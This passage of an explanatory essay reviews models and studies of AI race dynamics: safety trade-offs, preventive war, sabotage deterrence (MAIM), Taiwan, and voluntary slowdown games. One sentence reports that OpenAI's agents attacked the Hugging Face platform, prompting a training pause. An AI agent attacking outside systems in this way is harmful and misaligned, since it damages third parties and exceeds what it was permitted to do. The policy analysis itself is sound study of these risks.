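This matters for a country that is slightly ahead and wants to be far ahead. A might have to pass through a stage in which B is losing but still has a chance, which is when B would be most tempted to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues miss this danger because in their model B wins only if its score is higher than A's. Once A has chosen its safety level, B knows it will lose and never deploys anything.

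Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make the world more dangerous. In the example with *e* at 0.3, B waits because the immature system is too risky. If researchers halve the risk of disaster from 30% to 15%, and the system fails without disaster in another 45% of cases, deploying is worth 0.715 to B and waiting 0.70. B therefore deploys, creating a 15% risk of disaster from a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Larger improvements would still help, because a system with almost no risk would do little harm even if everyone used it. Any improvement would also reduce the danger if B already intended to deploy the immature system.

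### An experiment with a small race

These models describe competitors who calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of such a race. They paired participants recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, so nobody knew how long it would last.

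The player with more steps at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round. But the winner could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

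Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time.

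The rules of the game may help explain the first result. If both players choose safety for nine rounds, they tie and get 50 each from the prize. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole 100 unless a setback occurs. The risk of a setback is 10% in the group where the maximum is 90%, and about 7% in the group where it is 60%, so the expected prize is 90 in the first group and about 93 in the second. In both groups, a small risk could nearly double a player's winnings, as in the highly decisive races of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

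Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafe about 64% of the time, significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison. But about 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

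In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest regression, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607) for players who had just played safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. If such a player had a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the opponent, the chance would be about 65% after an unsafe one.

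The size of the effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs. The researchers warn against interpreting the result as causal.

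The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is even weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safety, being a step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was significant only if the regression included the player's first choice in the game. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to play unsafe. The same was true in the fullest regression when the player had just played unsafe and the opponent had played safe.

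Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled a population in which people copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, while at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. A safe first move could therefore lead to lasting safety, but only if reckless players faced a large enough risk themselves.

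In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so a player who lost the race had nothing to fear from the opponent's unsafe moves. This is the largest difference from advanced AI, where loss of control could harm both A and B whoever caused it. That might make B more cautious, since it could no longer escape the danger by losing. It might also make B more reckless, because if A is likely to cause a disaster anyway, B's caution protects B less. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger. Its players were also individuals competing for a few pounds, without the advisers, laws or public opinion that constrain governments.

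### Role-playing games

Role-playing games are closer to the real situation but harder to measure. One such game, Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, lets participants explore plausible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned them in a structured way.

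A game like this can show how a plan might go wrong. A player representing A may intend to pause once A is safely ahead, then find that B has misread the pause or that allies want the new technology immediately. Players may also notice problems that nobody had spotted on paper, such as a missing emergency contact or a vague promise. Officials can also use the games to practice, making their first mistakes before anything is at stake.

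These games are much less useful for estimating how often races end badly. The players lose nothing if the imaginary world is destroyed, and someone has to decide in advance how quickly AI improves and how dangerous it is. Intelligence Rising also aims to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so its designers have reason to include them. The facilitators base their judgements on watching people play, but may remember the dramatic games best. If researchers ran one scenario many times and gave A a randomly chosen lead, they could at least learn whether the lead changed how players behaved.

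### A pledge to pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

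This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since teams in their model take fewer precautions when their lead is small. A pledge that applies only to a clear leader might also seldom apply to anyone, because the top AI companies often change places, as Arbel and Tokson noted.

The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take over, but that depends on how the rival responds. Suppose A has a lead of 0.1, *e* is 0.8, and A binds itself to complete safety in a way that B can see. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The risk of disaster falls from 87.5% to about 10%. A loses the race, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.125 to 0.18.

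If A had a lead of 0.6, the same pledge would be a mistake. B could win only with a safety level below 0.4, so the risk would rise from 25% to about 60%. A would do better to stay ahead and be as careful as its lead allowed. In this example, an unconditional pledge is most valuable when the lead is small, which is when Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause.

A real rival might behave differently. If B would skip precautions whatever A did, A's pledge would only let B win the race. If A regarded B's victory as no better than a disaster, A would gain nothing by pledging. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence that competitors respond to each other's caution, but it is too weak to support much confidence about companies or states.

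Developers have also slowed down without a clear lead. In August 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended some of its own riskier training for several weeks that summer. Competition therefore does not rule out every pause, but these were short, covered only part of each company's work and came after the danger had become visible. A two-week pause sets a company back far less than an open-ended promise to stop until its safeguards are good enough. If the first serious loss of control is irreversible, a company that slows down only after an incident will have acted too late.

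## How the pursuit of a decisive lead can provoke attack

Even if A keeps control of its AI and means B no harm, B may conclude as A pulls ahead that this is its last chance to fight on fairly equal terms. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how a state could reach that conclusion without misjudging its rival or expecting an invasion.

### The promise a rising power cannot make

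B cannot rely on A to keep a promise of a fair share of whatever advanced AI makes possible. As in their dispute over territory, A could demand more once it was stronger.

In a simplified version of Fearon's argument, B attacks now if

chance of winning now − cost of war > share it expects to keep later.

Suppose B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now and expects to keep only 0.05 of what is at stake once A has advanced AI. If the damage to B from war would be 0.2 on the same scale, attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.05, so B attacks. If the damage would be 0.6, attacking is worth −0.1, so B waits even though it expects to end up with almost nothing. B attacks only if the damage would be less than 0.45.

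If war would also reduce A's payoff by 0.2, both would rather accept any lasting division that gave B between 0.3 and 0.7 than fight. B attacks only because A cannot guarantee such a division once A is strong.

A could try to compensate B in advance, but this may not be enough. Suppose the period before A becomes dominant accounts for a tenth of the total value at stake. If A gives B everything during that period and B keeps 5% of the rest, B gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, less than the 0.3 it expects from war.

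The speed of the change matters too. If B's chance of winning will fall only from 0.50 to 0.48 this year, it can accept A's concessions for a year and still fight on almost the same terms. If advanced AI would cut that chance to 0.05 within months, B would have little chance of winning after waiting a year.

In Fearon's account, B fears an attack less than the peace it would have to accept later. He illustrates this with Germany in 1914. German leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have destabilised their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but it could have broken the promise once its army had grown. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

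A state may also attack because striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that whichever of two states strikes first has an 80% chance of winning. No division of the stake can then remove both states' temptation to attack unless the damage they would suffer from war adds up to at least 60% of the stake's value. Fearon doubts that the fear of being struck first starts many wars by itself, but a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind such attacks, preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory.

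*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it. Fearon's theory also suggests that the rising state could reduce this risk by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. When a European power gained territory, it sometimes did this by allowing the others compensating gains. In the example, A would have to raise B's expected share from 0.05 to at least 0.3 by giving B something A could not later take back.

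### Two effects of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war, and they may also increase the share that B can expect to keep. B would lose far more in a full-scale nuclear war than 0.45 of almost any stake, so it would be very unlikely to choose one. A smaller attack that B thinks it can keep limited is more plausible.

Suppose a limited attack on A's AI programme gives B the same 0.5 chance of success, but B loses 0.1 by attacking and would lose three times the stake in a nuclear war. If B puts the chance of escalation to nuclear war at 10%, its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Attacking is then worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, more than the 0.05 it gets by waiting. If B puts the chance at 15%, attacking is worth −0.05, so it waits. A difference of five percentage points in B's estimate of a risk that nobody can measure therefore changes its decision.

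*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, contains differing views on how much danger to expect. In one chapter, Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which depended on size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

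If Fearon is right, B might expect to keep 0.4 instead of 0.05, because A still could not safely invade B or coerce it on vital matters. B would then do better to wait, even if its losses from war were only 0.2. A's lead would also be worth much less, because A could not force B to stop developing its technology. Fearon therefore sees little reason for a frantic arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He accepts that his argument would fail if AI gave one state something like mind control over its enemies.

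B's leaders might not share his confidence. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that deterrence depends on what leaders believe, whatever the technology can actually do. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked hopeless. B could make the same mistake if it wrongly believed that A was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

### The Manhattan Trap

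*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) turns this reasoning against the American case for racing. It accepts two of that case's assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or the factories that make its chips before the project succeeded.

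The same assumptions make the race dangerous in other ways. An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst system to lose control of, and the sudden progress needed to produce it would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of attack: its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is, cannot see how far the project has got, or think they can win. Katzke and Futerman reject all three as a basis for American policy.

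Suppose first that B doubts AI's importance. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's lead will be decisive, and expects to keep 0.05 if it is and 0.5 if it isn't, then waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41, more than the 0.3 it expects from war. B attacks only if it comes to think the chance of a decisive lead is above about 44%, so A might be able to race for some time without being attacked.

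Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would have no reason to race if its rivals were not interested. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race only because China is racing, but it is weaker against the argument from adversarial maturity, because B may eventually reach the limits of technology even if it ignores AI today. A might therefore want to use the years when B is not paying attention.

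A's own success may alert B to the danger. A single demonstration that raised B's estimate from 40% to 50% would make attack attractive. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate AI's military power, but notes that companies have strong incentives to do so because they want investment.

B might also understand AI's importance and still not attack. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States take the lead, collect the results through espionage and then use the technology more effectively. China's leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. In these cases B expects to keep much more than 0.05.

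Secrecy offers A less protection. Katzke and Futerman argue that energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal a large project. But these signs are better evidence of the project's size than of how close it is to success, and Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble measuring progress precisely.

A rival that cannot see the other side's progress need not attack at once. Suppose attacking now is worth 0.3 to B, and living under A's dominance is worth 0.05. B would lose 0.25 if A gained a decisive lead before B attacked. If B thinks there is a one-in-twelve chance of this each month, waiting a month lowers B's expected payoff by about 0.02, a small loss that could be worth accepting if B expects better intelligence. If the monthly chance were one in two, the expected loss would be 0.125.

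Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger would come from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states could misread each other. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Both could be right about A and B, since a short race gives them less time to misjudge each other but also makes B's loss of power more sudden.

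Better security does not remove the danger either. If B can steal A's research, it can keep up, so A gains little from racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that B has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the research. B might still not attack if it expected to win, but they reject this as a solution because it requires a close race, which would leave neither side much time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both get 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If state A thinks state B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect 10 × *p* from holding back and 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) from racing. A therefore does better to hold back whenever *p* is more than about 11%.

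That low threshold depends on the small payoff for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B would cooperate. If it were worth more than 10, A would do better to race whatever B did. Someone who expects A to win safely, avoid an attack and govern well could accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning and still reject these payoffs. Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to overturn the balance of power but give little thought to how rivals would respond.

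A shared fear of disaster does not guarantee restraint either. In another example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if it could reduce the risk from China to 5%.

### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

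Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend an attempt to make B's hostility a source of stability. The idea comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper Hendrycks wrote earlier that year with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that if a superpower saw a rival trying to turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, by covert interference or open physical damage. If each side expects this, neither gains from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

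*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such deterrence would need. Each state must say clearly which AI activities it will not tolerate, be able to detect them in a rival's project, and be able and willing to disrupt that project. Security at the leading projects has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for a rival state to see progress and interfere. Projects that depend on very large training runs could be easier to monitor and disrupt.

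B's threat of sabotage must be very reliable to deter A, because A may lose little if its bid fails. Suppose A's present position is worth 0.5, a successful bid for dominance is worth 1, and a bid that B sabotages leaves A with 0.4. A is better off trying, on average, if it has more than a one-in-six chance of escaping sabotage, so B must be able to stop at least 83% of attempts. If B has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, an 80% chance of deciding to act and a 90% chance of succeeding, it stops only about 65%.

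Nuclear deterrence can work with much less certainty. If a failed bid led to a nuclear war worth −3 to A, a one-in-eight chance of that war would be enough to deter A. B could likewise try to make its threat against A's AI more frightening by hinting at a wider war. But A might not believe that B would risk its own destruction to stop a training run.

### Where sabotage threats could fail

Critics have concentrated on the red line, the point at which a state would act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that an attack is an unmistakable trigger in nuclear deterrence, whereas AI progress is more gradual. If B says it will act once AI does most of A's AI research, A might put the share at 45% while B's spies put it at 60%, and the two would disagree about whether A had crossed the line. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which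 studies the dangers of superintelligence, compares the proposal with the standard conditions for deterrence. These include a clear red line and a credible threat, and the paper concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions.

A precise red line also has drawbacks. Mueller points out that a rival can learn from it how far it may safely go, and that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to choose a response. B could leave the line vague to keep A further away, but A might then cross it by accident.

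Both sides also have to know that the threat exists. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word". For example, an AI company's managers might start a training run without knowing that a foreign government regarded it as grounds for an attack.

Even a clear line is useless if B cannot see A crossing it. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for advanced AI, and A could spread the work over many sites or hide it among ordinary commercial projects. If the computing power needed halved every year, a project that requires a 1,000-megawatt data centre today would need only about 30 megawatts in five years. *Against racing to AGI* therefore predicts that any deterrence of this kind will be temporary. B would have an incentive to act while it still could, the same incentive that leads to preventive war.

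Dispersal also helps A recover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether a state could keep sabotaging the same rival, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the ability to sabotage in time. If each attack had a 65% chance of success, B would have only about an 11% chance of stopping five attempts in a row. Each attack might also teach A how to prevent the next one.

Sabotage could lead to war even if it succeeded. A might retaliate against the wrong country because it didn't know who was responsible, or it might mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter because the attacker hopes to escape blame. He adds that a state losing the race might welcome an exchange in which both sides damaged each other's AI, since the leader would lose more.

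In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and think suitable measures could make the resulting situation more stable. Mueller notes that "Superintelligence Strategy" even raised the possibility of deliberately leaving AI facilities open to attack so that a rival would feel less need to act early. He doubts this would be easy in the United States, where many private companies own AI systems and much of the infrastructure has backups. It would also conflict with protecting those facilities.

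*Against racing to AGI* supports part of this answer, finding that escalation is a danger both under deterrence and in an unrestrained race, but that deterrence at least buys time for safety research. But it adds that to enforce the threat for years, each state might need AI that strongly favours its own side and polices the other, and training systems to do this could make them more inclined to seek power. States might train their AI in much the same way without deterrence, so it is unclear how much deterrence adds to this risk.

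A more pessimistic article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the prize for being first is so large that deterrence fails and each side rushes to launch an unsafe system before the other. It calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology could be ruinous but fear losing the race even more. The article assumes that winning brings almost unlimited power and that defeat is worse than a shared disaster. A government that put its people's survival first could estimate the risks the same way and decide not to rush.

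If the threat of sabotage did work, A could not use a decisive lead to avoid adversarial maturity. A and B would approach the limits of technology more slowly, but they would still be enemies, and each would have spent years preparing to damage the other's most valuable projects. The delay would help only if they used it to settle their disputes.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is where competition over AI overlaps most directly with an older dispute. The island makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the ones that Nvidia designs. China claims it as part of its territory, and the United States might fight to defend it. A blockade or invasion that stopped the factories could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because export controls already deny Chinese developers many of the best chips.

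The effect of an attack on Taiwan would depend on how close A was to success. Suppose A's computing power would double every year with Taiwanese chips and stay constant without them. After one year without new chips, A would have half the computing power it had expected, and after three years an eighth. Its existing data centres would keep running, so an attack might badly delay a project three years from success but do little to stop one three months away.

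New chip factories outside Taiwan would gradually make A less dependent on the island. They could also persuade B that its opportunity to attack was disappearing, though probably too slowly to create much pressure in a single year. B would also lose from a war, since its own industries use Taiwanese chips. Capturing Taiwan's factories might not help, because they need foreign equipment and materials to keep working.

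In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that AI that improves targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. Once both sides had such AI, he thinks it would probably favour defence, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. Beijing might therefore see a temporary advantage in AI as a reason to act before its opponents caught up.

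Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had nothing to do with the war's outbreak. A country's AI project could then become a military target before it gave that country any advantage.

### Wars between smaller powers

A and B might also fight because of a war that neither started. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the direct rivalry of the great powers. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

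Kempkey and colleagues identify three ways such conflicts could spread. Great powers may back opposite sides and be drawn into the fighting, a danger Kempkey and colleagues see in Sudan and between India and Pakistan. Smaller wars may also damage trust, spread disinformation and lead countries to change patrons. Finally, armies may use these wars to test AI weapons, which shows rivals what the weapons can do and encourages them to build their own. A startling battlefield success could convince B that A's lead will be decisive.

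Kempkey and colleagues model the direct route by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. They do not calculate an overall probability, but invented numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose the three chances are 50%, 20% and 10%. Each smaller war then has a 1% chance of causing a great-power war, and 40 independent smaller wars have about a 33% chance of causing at least one. If AI doubled the chance that efforts to calm a crisis failed, that 33% would rise to about 55%.

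According to Kempkey and colleagues, none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts turned into a great-power war. They credit this to direct communication between the superpowers, hours to make decisions, looser control over allied forces, and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. The record is reassuring but does not prove that the risk was small. Even if each war had a 2% chance of escalating, there would be about a 45% chance that none of 40 wars did.

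AI could weaken some of these protections. Autonomous weapons might leave commanders only minutes to respond, and convincing fake messages could make leaders distrust genuine ones. But AI might also help leaders verify reports and manage a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues judge that more small wars would probably increase the risk of a great-power war, but they estimate only the direction of this effect, not its size. They do not show that a distant civil war is as dangerous as a direct confrontation between A and B.

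## When rivals slow down of their own accord

A and B might hold back without a treaty or a threat of sabotage if each thought slowing down served its own interests. Whether each thinks so depends on how dangerous a race looks, how much it would gain by winning, and what it expects the other to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a game in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. Racing improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country races, both suffer the same expected damage.

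Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. Each country has a 50% chance of coming first if both choose the same pace, but a country that holds back has only a 20% chance against one that races. If the expected damage from racing is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's listed first in each cell.

| Damage of 10 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
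| A races | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (70 rather than 50) or races (40 rather than 10). B is in the same position, so both race and get 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950.

Now suppose the expected damage is 40.

| Damage of 40 | B holds back | B races |
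|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| A races | 40, −20 | 10, 10 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Once both countries hold back, neither has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is also a stag hunt.

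In this example, racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30 units. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected damage from racing is less than 30 units and a stag hunt if it is more. If a disaster would do 200 units of damage to each country, the game changes when the risk of disaster from racing reaches 15%.

Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. If being first is worth 200 instead of 100, the extra chance of winning is worth 60, and damage of 40 no longer prevents a prisoner's dilemma. If being first is worth only 20, because the advantage is as small and temporary as Arbel and Tokson expect, the extra chance is worth 6, and even damage of 10 produces a stag hunt.

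A stag hunt can still end in a race. With damage of 40, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that B will too. With damage of 60, a 50% chance is enough. One side's mistaken belief can also lead both to race. If B thinks the damage is only 10, B will race, and so will A, even if A knows the true figure is 40. A government that wants restraint therefore has to convince its rival, as well as itself, of the danger.

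Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country causes as much danger as two, so A can't reduce the danger by holding back once B is racing. They note that the game would change if two racers caused more danger than one. For example, if one racer causes damage of 40 and two cause 80, A gets −20 by holding back against a racing B and −30 by racing too. A then does best by holding back, whatever B does.

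In another version of the game, countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI, and each can threaten to race for good if the other ever does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with damage of 10, ignoring any profits before AGI arrives, A gets 50 by holding back for as long as B does. If A races, it gets 70 if AGI arrives before B responds and 40 if it arrives later. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, A can expect 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 43 from racing, so B's threat is enough to deter it. When the chance is 50%, A can expect 55 from racing, and the threat fails. Restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, or if B takes longer to notice that A has sped up.

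Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring speed until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is their judgement about the present, since the algebra is consistent with either game and they do not estimate the size of the prize or the damage.

### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Once the more capable company's AI passes the threshold, both companies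 risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

A company's profits rise by α for each unit of capability it adds and fall by β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is greater than β, both earn more when they advance together. If both start at the safety threshold, they can race, which makes their profits grow at α − β but increases the danger. Or they can slow to *g*, the speed at which safety improves. Their profits then grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no risk.

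Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard, *h*. This is the constant yearly risk of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If *r* is the rate at which the companies discount future profits, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

in multiples of current yearly profit. Pacing is at least as good for the pair when

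*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Racing makes profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, and the companies would accept up to a 2% yearly risk of losing everything for those two extra points. The cutoff rises with the growth at stake, so if profits grew by 10% a year in a race, the companies would accept up to a 5% risk.

A race can continue above this cutoff even though both companies would prefer that they both slow down. When both slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. A company that slows down alone loses the growth without that benefit, so it needs a stronger reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium, where neither company gains by changing its strategy alone, until *h* exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this second cutoff is 0.05. The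 table uses these figures with a discount rate of 12%.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Can permanent pacing be an equilibrium? | Can always racing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10 | 11.1 | No | Yes |
| 3% a year | 10 | 9.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 6% a year | 10 | 7.1 | Yes | No |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down. The leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Threats cannot produce pacing in the top row, because the punishment for racing would be a joint race, which both companies prefer.

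Partial progress on safety can therefore backfire, as Stafford and colleagues also found. If researchers cut the hazard of a race from 3% to 1%, two companies that had been pacing themselves safely would start to race. Making the safety threshold rise faster favours pacing instead.

Companies do not always slow down, even when the hazard is high, because models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause and pausing reduces growth. Suppose the two companies are level and the hazard is 3% a year however far they are above the threshold. With the figures in the table, they would stop and wait for safety to catch up if that took up to about 2.1 years, but would keep racing if it took longer. Starting late can therefore rule out voluntary restraint, even though the hazard is the same.

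In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower always races until it catches up. A leader that paces trades its lead for safety. A company might accept this, but a state that wanted its lead to prevent adversarial maturity would be giving up the means to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The companies in their model lose only profits in a disaster, so governments that also count the deaths should want to slow down at a much lower risk. But neither company in the model can conquer the other or win permanently. If one government thinks the other could use a lead to end its independence, it has far more to fear from its rival's progress than a company has from a competitor's better product.

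### Hidden progress

Companies usually release models some time after developing them, and ChinaTalk put the usual delay for leading American companies at about two months. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that new capabilities stay secret and earn nothing for a fixed time. A company could then race in secret while its rival kept to the slower pace. By the time the rival noticed, it could not close the gap by racing.

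A longer delay before rivals detect progress makes cheating more attractive. In the example with a 2% cutoff, a constant hazard of 2.1% a year allows pacing only if progress stays hidden for no more than about four months. At 3% a year, pacing can last even if progress stays hidden for nearly four years. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can last regardless of the delay once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff.

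Companies could therefore benefit from showing each other what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Openness is more useful when companies can respond to what they learn, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model by punishing a rival that speeds up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that close competitors may take more risks when they know where they stand, but in their model each side chooses its precautions only once.

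### A contest for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. It models three companies during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

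| | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The common rule that is best for the companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Companies race so fast for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest of the loss falls on its rivals. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, although some company will win it even if they all go slowly. In Gan's main example, a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning.

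These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model cannot show how fast real companies would race. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the companies gain much less from the rule.

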